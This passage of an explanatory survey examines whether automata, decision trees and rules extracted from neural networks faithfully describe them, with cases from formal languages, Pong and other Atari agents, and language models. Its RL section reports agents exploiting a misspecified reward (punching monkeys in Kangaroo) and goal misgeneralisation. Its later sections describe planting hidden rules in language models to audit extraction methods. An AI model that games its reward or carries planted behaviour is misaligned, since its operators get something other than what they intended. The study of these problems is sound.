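The appendix to the same paper describes an LSTM trained on strings of lower-case letters and digits in which the digits 1 to 5 must all occur in ascending order. The network scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the target automaton.

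An analyst who stopped there would have had a surrogate identical to the intended rule, with 100% fidelity on both sets, and no reason to doubt the network. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. This had to be a network error, because the automaton under test was the target itself. The search then found four more errors, each a few letters followed by 11, although the network correctly rejected other strings of the same form, such as "dnm11".

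At the time limit the automaton had 118 states. It agreed with the network on the whole training set and on more than 99.9% of random strings of every length sampled. The simple target automaton would have done about as well, because the researchers only used networks that reached 99.9% accuracy on random strings. These scores therefore barely distinguish the target automaton, which hides the network's fault, from the 118-state automaton, which includes at least part of it.

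The extracted automaton can still differ from the target in size. In the extended version of the paper, Weiss and colleagues treat a large automaton for a simple target as a sign that the network has failed to generalise. They extracted an automaton with 441 states from a GRU trained on lists in JSON format, again with 100% training and test accuracy. The target needs only a handful of states. The size is a useful warning, but few people would learn much from reading 441 states, and an analyst who does not know the target has no small automaton to compare them with.

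### Moore machines from transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, let each position draw on all earlier positions at once instead of carrying a state forward from letter to letter. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) still apply the same procedure to them in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, using the activations just before the output layer as the state. Their surrogates are Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states each carry one of several labels instead of only "accept" or "reject".

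The researchers trained small one-layer transformers, three per language, on 10,000 strings of length 32 to predict which state of the target automaton each string leads to. They tested the networks on strings of length 100. To tell a wrong network from a wrong extraction, they scored the network against the language and the extracted machine against the network, and separately counted how often the extracted machine was the target automaton. The percentages below refer to the last ten positions of the test strings. "Ones" contains only strings of 1s, "First" contains all strings that begin with 1, and "Grid" tracks a walker on a row of three squares who stays put when a step would lead off the edge. "Brackets" treats 0 and 1 as opening and closing brackets, nested at most two deep.

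| Language | Training strings | Network against language | Machine against network | Target extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | all kinds | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets | all kinds | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Grid | all kinds | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| First | all kinds | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Parity | all kinds | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |
| Ones | accepted only | 0% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
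| First | accepted only | 41.7% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Brackets | accepted only | 0% | 62.1% | 0 of 3 |

The two percentages in the Grid row are equal because the extracted machine was identical to the target in all three runs. Every disagreement between the machine and the network was therefore a mistake by the network that the machine did not reproduce. The Brackets networks also made such mistakes. They were right on the last ten positions but made their first error after about 45 letters on average.

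The Parity results are more troubling. The three transformers stayed correct for only about 17 letters on average and did no better than guessing at length 100, yet the procedure extracted the exact two-state automaton from two of them. As in the worked example above, L* can propose the right rule after five answers about very short strings, and the walk through the regions can finish without reaching a string long enough to show that the transformer doesn't follow that rule. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method extracts the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language, but their table shows that extracting the correct automaton doesn't prove that the transformer has learned it. The only reason to distrust the extracted Parity automata is the transformers' 49.6% accuracy on long strings.

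The lower part of the table contains the purest examples in this literature of surrogates that faithfully reproduce a wrong rule. When trained only on accepted strings, the networks for Ones never saw a 0. They therefore did not learn the target automaton's second state, a "garbage" state that any 0 leads to and no string can leave. The extracted machine has only the other state, so it gives the same output for every string. It matched the networks at every position but did not match the language at any of the last ten positions. The same happened with First, where strings that begin with 0 lead to the garbage state. Grid and Parity have no garbage state, and training on accepted strings alone made little difference to them.

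This is the simplest form of the problem of absent conflict inputs, because "always give the same answer" and "check for a 0" agree on every string of 1s. Adriaensen and Maene connect the outcome with earlier work which found that transformers tend towards functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips, and a constant function's output never changes.

They also show that a popular measure, "sequence accuracy", can hide the fault. Many studies train a network to predict which letters may come next, then count a string as accepted only if the network permits every letter in it and permits the string to end there. One forbidden letter is enough to reject a string, so the network's predictions after that letter don't affect the score. A network can therefore reach 100% without learning the garbage state.

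In 2024, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracted an automaton from the imitator. Adriaensen and Maene object that the resulting automaton is aligned with the imitator's states, not the transformer's. The imitator also adds a fourth object to the comparison and another possible source of error in the surrogate.

### A grammar that leaves out the strings it never tried

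Some extraction methods build part of the expected answer into their queries. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026), a preprint of work in progress, examines one such method, VPL*, which extracts grammars for nested structures. Unlike a DFA, such a grammar can describe balanced brackets at any depth. VPL* runs the network only on strings whose brackets match and records "reject" for every other string.

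They applied a version of it to a transformer that another researcher had trained on balanced brackets, and it returned exactly the intended grammar, in two rules. Then they ran the network on the 78 unbalanced strings that the learner had marked as rejected, and the network accepted 33. When they changed the learner to use the network's real answers, it tried 12,001 unbalanced strings, of which the network accepted 9,535. A little under half of the accepted strings had too many closing brackets, and the rest had too many opening ones. A single accepted string is enough to refute the grammar as a description of the network. The proportions don't estimate how often the network accepts unbalanced strings in general, because the learner chose the strings.

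The statistical guarantee that comes with the extraction is no help here. Before accepting an automaton at the i-th equivalence query, the method compares it with recorded answers on

n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random samples, which ensures that an automaton wrong on more than a share ε of samples passes with probability at most δ. With both set to 0.005, that is more than 1,000 samples per query. The recorded answers include the automatic rejections, however, so the guarantee holds for a network that rejects all unbalanced strings, whether or not the real one does.

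Da Silva and Yovine also ran the procedure on targets with known behaviour, as controls. On 15 languages that grammars of this type can describe exactly, the targets accepted none of 24,228 unbalanced or otherwise ill-matched strings. Another target accepted every string, but VPL* still extracted a grammar of well-matched strings from it. The two-rule grammar extracted from the transformer would therefore have been the same whether the network rejected all unbalanced strings or accepted all of them.

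A second transformer by the same researcher rejected every non-empty string in the sample. The extraction returned a one-state automaton, which correctly described the network even though the network was useless.

### Beyond small alphabets and short rules

Much of the remaining work tries to make extraction less computationally demanding or more widely applicable. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, drop the regions and look for counterexamples by systematic testing guided by the current automaton, which requires no access to the network's internals. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with another learner, KV, which adds states in smaller steps. This makes it easier to stop early when a network's behaviour fits no finite automaton, as might have been useful for the email network. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud,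 in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep the regions but separate them with flat boundaries that take less computation. Their equivalence check covers words only up to the length of the longest training string, so it would miss faults that appear only in longer strings.

Two recent papers address the gap between these exercises and ordinary data. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite alphabets, such as streams of measurements, though its evaluation again starts with the Tomita grammars. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a formal reduction from decoder-only transformers, the kind that generate text, to automata whose transitions have numerical weights. The reduction scales exponentially with one of the parameters, which the paper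 gives as a reason why verification through automata has not reached practical language models.

Two other differences make these methods harder to apply to a task like detecting bruised apples. Most of these experiments use a target that has a short description in the same form as the surrogate, so an analyst knows beforehand that a small correct automaton exists. Nobody knows whether "bruised" has a short description in terms of firmness and colour. Every string over the alphabet is also a legitimate input with a definite answer, so researchers can generate conflict inputs as soon as they suspect a fault. A random combination of sensor readings may correspond to no possible apple, and then there is no right answer to compare with.

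The faults are also unlike the lane number. Apart from the missing garbage states, they are irregular; for example, the network accepts "blw11" and rejects "dnm11" for no reason anyone has found. Formal languages are therefore good for testing whether an extraction method can distinguish a bad network from a bad surrogate. They provide much less evidence on how often networks learn a simple misleading cue that a person could name, partly because strings sampled to fit a grammar seldom contain such a cue unless someone adds it.

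## Game-playing agents whose extracted decision trees follow the wrong cue

Faults in game-playing agents are easier to describe than the irregular faults of the formal-language networks. Objects on a game screen often move together, so an agent can score well by responding to the wrong one, and a decision tree extracted from the agent may show which object it is following. The best-documented example comes from Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that slide up and down.

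The agents here are networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, and training makes it more likely to take those that lead to more reward, such as points. Researchers often judge an extracted tree by the reward it collects when it plays in the agent's place.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used method for turning such an agent into a decision tree. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to games with several agents. The procedure is a loop:

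1. Let the trained agent play, and record every state of the game that it encounters.
2. Label each state with the action that the agent takes there.
3. Draw a sample from the labelled states, picking a state more often the more a wrong action would cost in it.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
5. Let the tree play, label the states it reaches with the agent's actions, add them to the earlier data and return to step 3.
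6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that did best.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a now and follows its own policy afterwards, V(s) is the total if it follows its policy from the start, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose the ball is moving away and the agent will collect 5 more points on average whatever it does next. The weight is zero, and VIPER ignores the state. If the ball is about to reach the paddle and the worst action would cut the expected total to 4 points, the weight is 1.

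For agents without a Q-function, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action. A state then has a large weight if the agent almost never takes one of the actions there, even if taking that action would barely reduce its reward.

VIPER's weighting deliberately departs from plain fidelity by favoring reward over agreement with the expert. Bastani and colleagues construct a game of T steps in which the expert earns T points. The policy "always go left" differs from the expert on only a fixed number of steps, however long the game, but earns nothing. "Always go right" differs on a constant share of the steps and earns almost as much as the expert. Plain agreement ranks "always go left" higher, which is an extreme case of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. The weighting may matter less in practice than this example suggests. In *Interpretable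 and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees of the same size played Atari Pong about equally well on average with and without it.

### Why the visited states matter

VIPER lets the tree play because the tree's own actions determine which states it encounters. Bastani and colleagues prove that the reward a tree loses relative to the agent is exactly T times the average loss from its actions, averaged over the states the tree visits, so mistakes in states it never reaches don't matter. But a tree fitted only to the agent's games has no training examples for the states that its own mistakes lead to. As Bewley warned, its fidelity can therefore be high in the states the agent visits but low in those the tree reaches when it plays.

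Both sets of states come from the ordinary game, so if two objects stay together whoever is playing, neither set contains many conflict inputs, and a shortcut is hard to detect. Step 3 doesn't help, because the weight measures how bad a wrong action would be, not whether two cues point to different actions. TREPAN could separate such cues by inventing inputs, but VIPER only uses states that occur in play.

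Bastani and colleagues could check one of their trees more thoroughly in a toy version of Pong because they knew its exact equations of motion. The tree scored perfectly in play, but a verification program found a starting state from which it missed the ball. Making the paddle slightly longer solved the problem. They could not attempt the same proof for Atari Pong because they did not have its equations of motion. The toy version also replaces the opponent with a wall, so an agent has no opponent to follow.

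### The Pong tree

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels. A program reads the objects and their positions from the game's memory. Fixed functions compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and a small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree. For comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary networks that receive only the screen's pixels. The object-based agents won by 17.2 points on average and the pixel-based ones by 16.4. A human player won by 14.6, and random play lost by 20.7.

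The researchers then traced the tree's decision in one state of the game. The action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the tree largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game programs the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a short delay. The researchers ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The two heights had a Pearson correlation of 99.6%, a Spearman correlation of 99.5% and a Kendall correlation of 96.4%.

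A correlation this high makes the opponent's paddle almost as useful a cue as the ball. The playing area is about 156 pixels high. If the ball spends about equal time at every height, a Pearson correlation of 99.6% means the opponent's position predicts the ball's with a typical error of about four pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so an agent that copies the opponent will usually be in the right place to hit the ball. The correlation might be somewhat lower in a good agent's games, because winning a point requires getting the ball past the opponent.

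Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent relies more on the paddle than on the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. Flickering would better explain this behaviour in a pixel-based network than in an agent that reads positions from the game's memory.

Nothing about the pixel-based agents had looked suspicious. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles, the three moving objects a person would probably watch. The researchers then ran the agents on NoEnemy, a modified game in which the opponent plays normally but is invisible. Both the pixel-based and the object-based agents fell to the level of random play. Pixel-based agents trained with a different algorithm, DQN, showed similar drops.

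Finally, they removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These could play both the original game and NoEnemy, winning by 17.5 points on average in the original. An agent can therefore play well without seeing the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues report scores for the Pong tree but no fidelity figure. A high figure would have been little help in identifying which cue the tree follows, since in ordinary games a tree that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent choose the same action most of the time.

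### Does the network follow the opponent too?

The tree describes, at most, the small object-based network from which VIPER extracted it. The pixel-based networks learned separately and from different inputs, so the tree is not a surrogate for them and cannot show that their importance maps are wrong. The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, and the pixel-based agents turned out to need it. But the maps did not show how the networks used each object, so people assumed the most sensible explanation.

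The object-based agent's drop in performance on NoEnemy is partly circular as evidence about its network, because the agent's final policy is the tree, and a tree that tests the distance to the opponent must fail when the opponent disappears. Checking whether the tree matches the network's rule would require running the small network itself on the modified game, and the discussion of the results doesn't separate the network from the tree. VIPER could have built a tree that tests the opponent's paddle even if the network followed the ball, because their 99.6% correlation leaves little in the data to distinguish them.

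The pixel-based networks were tested directly, but hiding the opponent's paddle produced screens unlike any in their training. A network that follows the ball correctly might still fail on such a screen if some of its internal calculations require a second paddle. The fall to random play therefore shows that the networks depend on the opponent's presence, but it is weaker evidence that they follow the opponent instead of the ball.

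LazyEnemy, another modified game, avoids most of this difficulty. The opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Suppose it hits the ball at height 60 and stays there, while the ball bounces off the edge and arrives on the agent's side at height 140. An agent that follows the ball moves to 140, while one that copies the opponent waits at 60 and misses by 80 pixels. All the usual objects are on the screen, so these are proper conflict inputs, although a motionless opponent is a little unusual.

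| Game | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Plays well | Plays well |
| NoEnemy | Plays well, unless the missing paddle disrupts it | Fails |
| LazyEnemy | Plays well | Misses when the ball changes height |

Delfosse and colleagues cite LazyEnemy and NoEnemy as evidence against the importance maps, but they give no separate score for LazyEnemy in their discussion. Kohler and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Delfosse paper, describe LazyEnemy as a game on which many policies fail.

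The retrained agents show that the shortcut is avoidable, but they are a poor control for the extraction because the opponent is not among their inputs, so a tree extracted from them cannot include it. A better control would be an agent that has the opponent among its inputs and is known to follow the ball. Delfosse and colleagues may have trained such agents in a separate experiment, where they gave extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball and observed that the agents did not rely on the opponent. If VIPER had extracted a tree based on the ball from one of these agents, the original tree would be much stronger evidence about the network it came from.

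I think the results together make it likely that agents trained on ordinary Pong depend heavily on the opponent's paddle. They don't establish how accurately this particular tree describes its network.

### An editable program for the same game

Kohler and colleagues extracted a second surrogate for Pong with their method INTERPRETER. It uses the same loop as VIPER, but its trees can compare two features in a single test, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball, and it converts the finished tree into a short Python program that a person can edit. The Pong program wins by 15.5 points. Only one of its six tests uses the opponent's height, and that test applies only when the ball is in roughly the opponent's half of the screen. The most important feature is the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball.

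This account of how to play Pong differs noticeably from the one in Delfosse and colleagues' tree. The two networks may have learned different policies, which underspecification allows. Or they may have learned similar policies, and the extraction methods picked out different cues that almost always agree.

Even a single test on the wrong cue reduced performance. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that line and changed nothing else, the program played the original game as well as before and no longer lost performance on LazyEnemy. This edit locates the fault more precisely than hiding the opponent does, because it changes only the suspected rule. But it leaves the network unchanged, so the edited program could be a worse description of the network than the original program was.

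Another experiment in the same paper serves as a rough control, though the paper does not present it as one. Kohler and colleagues ran INTERPRETER on a human expert's schedule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. The schedule applies amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program chose exactly the same actions, a fidelity of 100%. Yet its tests compare a nitrogen reading with the number of days, the grain weight, the growth stage or the biomass, and none uses the number of days alone. These quantities all change with the date in a normal season, but if growth were stunted, the program and the schedule could easily disagree.

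The features the program relies on make sense, as an agronomist confirmed, but the expert it was extracted from followed a calendar. The program matched the expert perfectly in ordinary seasons, even though the extraction had replaced a known cue with others that accompany it. The same substitution could have happened in Pong.

A failed extraction is easier to notice when the surrogate earns low reward than when it plays well for the wrong reason. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER's trees play poorly when they approximate the expert poorly. INTERPRETER's programs of up to 64 nodes could not match the network at Tennis, which is similar to Pong but more complicated, or control two of the simulated walking robots.

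### Agents that pursue the wrong reward

Some extracted trees reveal a different fault, in which the agent earns points without pursuing the game's intended goal. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues' agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, according to the manual, but the agent's reward comes from killing enemies. The joey and the divers had little importance in INTERPRETER's programs for these games. Kohler and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they watched the original networks play, so the evidence about the networks does not depend on the programs in this case.

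These agents do what they are rewarded for, and the designers chose the wrong reward. They are not pursuing the right goal through a misleading cue, so adding conflict inputs to the training games would change nothing. When Delfosse and colleagues instead rewarded progress towards the joey, the agents completed the level. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the Seaquest program that sends the submarine up when a diver is present. The submarine then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

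### A policy that is already a tree

Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), removes the extraction step. Its method, SYMPOL (symbolic on-policy reinforcement learning), trains a decision tree directly by gradient descent while the tree interacts with the game. The tree is itself the agent, so there is no separate network to which it could be unfaithful.

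The tree can still follow the wrong rule. In DistShift, a small grid world, the agent is supposed to walk to a goal square, but the tree that SYMPOL learned follows the walls, which happens to lead to the goal in the training grid. Marton classes this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal during training. Delfosse and colleagues describe a similar result from CoinRun, a platform game whose training levels always had a coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

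Reading a SYMPOL tree is enough to establish the learned policy, whereas the Pong tree needed further tests on the network. Someone still has to notice that the rule depends on walls rather than the goal, and a grid where following the walls leads away from the goal will confirm it. Marton also shows the original tree and a retrained one on randomised versions of the grid. SYMPOL cannot explain an existing network, so it only helps someone who is free to use a tree from the start.

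### Higher fidelity, and a test for weaknesses in the agent

If an extracted tree describes its agent inaccurately, one response is to optimise more directly for fidelity. Fidelity-induced policy extraction, a method from 2023, adds a measure of agreement with the original agent to the reward used to train the surrogate. It is meant to fix a problem with earlier methods, which could increase the surrogate's reward while making its decisions less like the agent's. This is the right correction for someone who wants to understand the agent. In Pong, it should produce a tree that imitates the network more closely, including any shortcut. But if agreement is still measured only on ordinary games, it will not show whether the network follows the ball or the paddle.

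Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extract rules from agents whose actions are numbers, such as the torque of a motor. Each rule gives a linear formula for the action in one region of the state space. For Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, two rules perform as well as the network. To learn from a wider range of states, the method groups the visited states into clusters, so that the most common situations do not dominate, and adds random noise to the states before querying the network for its action. Later rounds add states in which the rules and the network differ strongly. The resulting data include some states that the agent never visited, but small random changes will rarely separate two cues as far as LazyEnemy does.

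Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure fidelity as the mean squared difference between the rules' actions and the network's. Across nine control tasks, rules with a smaller difference did not always get more reward. The same was true of Bewley's car-driving trees.

Their most useful addition is a way to look for weaknesses in the agent itself. Many control tasks are symmetric, so a rule that works in one situation should also work in its mirror image. The test has four steps:

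1. Take one or more extracted rules and mirror their regions by reversing the sign of selected features. Keep the formula for the action.
2. Let the original network control the agent, but override it with a mirrored rule whenever the state falls in that rule's region.
3. Compare the average reward over 500 episodes with that of the network alone over 1,500 episodes.
4. If the reward is significantly higher, the network was making poor decisions in the mirrored region.

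In Swimmer, a jointed body has to propel itself through a fluid. An extracted tree with a single split separated states in which the body was folded and generating thrust from states in which it was recovering. Applying the thrust rule to the mirrored region increased the reward, which suggests that the network had not fully learned the body's symmetry. In Lunar Lander, mirroring one rule along one feature exposed a weakness in two of nine runs with trees of depth one and in eight of nine with depths up to five, with a largest improvement of 5.8%.

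The test doesn't require a list of suspected shortcuts, and the surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate, as with the automaton for email addresses. The analyst only has to know that the task is symmetric and trust the reward. But failing to find an improvement proves little, because the researchers mirror only a random selection of rules.

The mirrored-rule test would probably miss the Pong shortcut. Turning Pong upside down moves the ball and the opponent's paddle together, so their positions still match, and an agent that follows the opponent loses almost no reward in the original game. The reward can reveal this shortcut only in a game where the opponent stops following the ball, and someone has to suspect that the agent relies on the opponent before building such a game.

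## Language models with planted rules and with unknown ones

Nobody knew in advance which cue the Pong network followed, so nobody could check whether its extracted tree was right. In a planted-rule test, the experimenter installs a known behaviour in a model, runs the extraction without revealing the behaviour, and scores whether the extraction recovers the rule. The apple plant could do this by training a second network to follow the lane, then checking whether the analyst's routine returns a lane rule.

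The score compares the surrogate with the learned policy and leaves out task accuracy, since planted rules are usually ones nobody would want. The test still needs a control model, because without one an extraction method that reported the lane for every network would pass.

### Fourteen planted rules

It is easy to plant a rule in a language model, because an instruction in the prompt can change the model's behaviour without any training. Sovrano (2026), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, used such instructions to test several extraction methods, including a new one called RuleSHAP. The five models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model had to explain thousands of topics in climate action, health and gender equality. A small program around the model looked up scores for each topic and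 added an instruction if the scores met a condition.

| Kind of condition | Condition on the topic's scores (1 to 5) | What the model had to do | Planted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | Commonality of 4 or less | Write one short sentence instead of several paragraphs | 3 |
| Conjunction | Commonality of 2 or less and positivity of 3 or more | Write several paragraphs, with a negative slant if positivity is 4 or more | 5 |
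| Disconnected | As for the conjunction, plus a separate condition: interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 | As above, plus convoluted wording under the separate condition | 6 |

For example, "air pollution" had a commonality score of 5, so under the single-feature condition the model wrote three long paragraphs about it. "Age and gender parity measures" scored 2, so the model wrote one sentence about it. Each of the 14 planted rules pairs a condition with a measure it affects, such as length. The rules come from only three sets of instructions, so they are not 14 independent tests.

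Most rule-extraction methods need numerical data, so Sovrano scored both the topics and the explanations. The model under test rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, including commonality, technical complexity, controversy and positivity. Seven measures described each explanation: its length, a readability index, its sentiment, its subjectivity, and three ratings by a language model acting as judge. The extraction methods processed only these scores, not the text.

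RuleFit, an established method, grows many small decision trees, treats each path through a tree as a candidate rule, and keeps a limited set of rules whose weighted sum predicts the output. SHAP does not produce rules. It estimates each feature's importance by averaging how much the output changes when that feature joins different combinations of the others. RuleSHAP uses these importances twice. Its trees are more likely to split on important features, and its final step chooses the rule weights w that minimise

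½‖v − Xw‖² + α Σ |wⱼ| / (ρⱼ + ε)

where v holds the measured outputs, X records which rules apply to which topics, α sets the strength of the penalty, ρⱼ is the average importance of the features in rule j, and ε prevents division by zero. A rule built on important features therefore pays a smaller penalty and is more likely to survive.

The ranking measure is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A planted rule earns 1 if the top-ranked extracted rule matches it exactly, ½ if the first match comes second, and so on. MRR@1 counts only the top place, so it is simply the share of planted rules that came back in first position. With 14 rules in each of five models, the maximum is 70, and the reported averages correspond to these counts:

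| Method | Single feature (of 15) | Conjunction (of 25) | Disconnected (of 30) | All (of 70) | MRR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 0.314 |
| RuleSHAP without importances | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.186 |
| RuleSHAP | 10 | 18 | 12 | 40 | 0.571 |

The reported gain of 82% is the rise from 0.314 to 0.571. It comes mostly from the conjunctions, of which RuleFit missed 17 and RuleSHAP only 7. Both methods missed most of the disconnected rules. A path through a tree covers one unbroken range of each feature, but scores of 1, 3 and 5 have gaps between them.

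Much of the gain also depends on the language-model judge. On the measures that need no judge, MRR@1 averages about 0.74 for RuleSHAP and 0.57 for RuleFit, a gain of only 30%.

Sovrano also checked whether the top-ranked rule picked out the same topics as the planted condition, even if its wording differed. The median Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. These scores are nearly the same, although RuleSHAP returned the exact rule nearly twice as often. Exact matching may be too strict, since a rule with one superfluous condition counts as a miss. But 0.75 is well short of perfect agreement, so many of the inexact rules must also have applied to the wrong topics.

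A reader who did not know the planted rules would find them harder to identify than these scores suggest, because RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. In the best cases, the ranking makes the planted rule easy to find. For GPT-4o with the disconnected instructions, the top rule was "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5" on a scale from 0 to 1. This is exactly the planted condition for long explanations, and the rule's weight was 18 times that of the next rule.

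### Does an instructed rule behave like a learned one?

An instructed rule is probably easier to recover than one acquired in training. The program around the model checks whether the topic is common, and the model only has to follow an instruction such as "write one short sentence". The extraction recovers a few lines of ordinary code from their effects, and the model's weights contain no trace of the condition.

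The condition also uses the same 11 scores that the extraction takes as input, so the extraction can always express the right answer. If the apple plant had never logged the lane, no tree could have included it, and the analyst would have found some combination of softness and colour instead. With a learned shortcut, nobody can be sure that the relevant cue is in the table.

One disadvantage of planting a rule by instruction rather than by training is that the model may not follow it. Sovrano measured how strongly commonality and length were related under the single-feature condition, using a statistic that runs from 0 to 1. The value was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini and 0.15 for the smaller Llama. A low value could mean that few topics scored 5, or that the model often ignored the instruction. If the model ignored the instruction, the planted rule was not its policy, and an extraction that missed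 the rule may have been correct.

Other interpretability methods have also done better on planted behaviours than on natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read a model's internal activations. All three had helped auditors find quirks that experimenters had fine-tuned into a model, but none helped predict how editing a prompt would change behaviour that had not been planted. They also cite work by Hase and Potts on training models to explain themselves, in which one method gained 35 percentage points when the prompt contained a planted hint but 2 points on more general benchmark questions. RuleSHAP's 40 out of 70 is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the share of unplanted rules it would find than as an estimate of that share.

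### A classifier that learned Spanish instead of code

Experimenters can also plant a shortcut in the training data, which the model then has to learn by itself. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to answer X for code passages in Spanish and Y for prose in English. Either the language or the kind of text was therefore enough to determine the answer for every training passage. The researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, which were not in the fine-tuning data, and it answered according to the language.

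The researchers repeated the contest with 37 features of text, including code, hedging, slant, figurative language and sycophancy. These gave 663 usable pairs, each trained in both possible pairings, for 1,326 contests. The researchers gave each feature a strength, similar to a chess rating, and predicted the margin of each contest from the difference between the two strengths. For pairs left out of the calculation, the strengths explained 74% of the variance in the margin and predicted the winner 92.4% of the time. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases.

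Someone who knows which cues coincide in the training data could use such a ranking to guess which one the network will follow, but the guess depends on how the classifier is made. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the language model's activations as input. The cue strengths for probes predicted the winner for 96.5% of pairs, but correlated only weakly with the strengths for fine-tuning. The same passages can therefore produce different shortcuts in a probe and a fine-tuned model.

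A faithful surrogate of the fine-tuned classifier would apply one test, answering X if the passage is in Spanish and Y otherwise. It would reproduce the classifier's wrong rule, and only the conflict inputs, Spanish prose and English code, would distinguish it from a surrogate that tests for code. It would still be a simplification, since the researchers measured how strongly the classifier favoured each feature, and a classifier that favours one feature may not follow it on every input.

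The experiment also suggests how to build a control model. When the fine-tuning prompt told the model to distinguish code from prose, the classifier learned to use that distinction from the same passages. If an extraction method returned the same rule for both classifiers, it would be describing the passages, not the networks.

These results are tentative. An AI system ran most of the experiments, and other language models wrote and labelled the passages. The researcher who wrote up the results gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct, and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

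### Rules extracted from ordinary classifiers

Most fine-tuned classifiers come without a list of two candidate cues. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, extract rules from such classifiers using words that they read off the classifier's internal activations:

1. Run the classifier on a text and translate its activations at intermediate layers into words from its own vocabulary.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, leaving out the names of the classes. A word counts as "on" for a text if it appears at any position in any of the chosen layers.
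3. Rank the words by how much more often they are on for one verdict than for the other, going by the classifier's own verdicts, and keep the top few as variables.
4. Fit a rule that predicts the verdict from these variables. It is either a weighted sum with a threshold or a logical formula with at most five terms.
5. Freeze the rule and measure its fidelity on new texts.

A word can be active even when it doesn't occur in the text. In one message classified as toxic, "hate" was active at the words "dark" and "shameless". On average, under 10% of activations were literal matches.

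Rules with one variable agreed with the classifiers on 76.7% of test inputs, averaged over six two-way tasks. Agreement rose to 81.1% with two variables and 88.8% with 16. The table gives the results for weighted sums of 16 variables and for a comparison rule that used up to 16 words from the text.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Rule's fidelity | Rule's accuracy | Fidelity using literal words |
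|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 90.5% | 84.3% | 80.8% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 95.3% | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 90.5% | 84.3% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 66.3% |

None of these results shows that the rules are the intended ones. Accuracy is measured against the labels of the same datasets, so a rule that used a misleading cue would count as accurate if the cue matched the labels throughout the dataset. The same was true of Craven and Shavlik's trees. The spam rule's variables, such as "click" and "cash", sound reasonable, but so did the nitrogen readings in the program extracted from the maize schedule, and that schedule actually followed the calendar.

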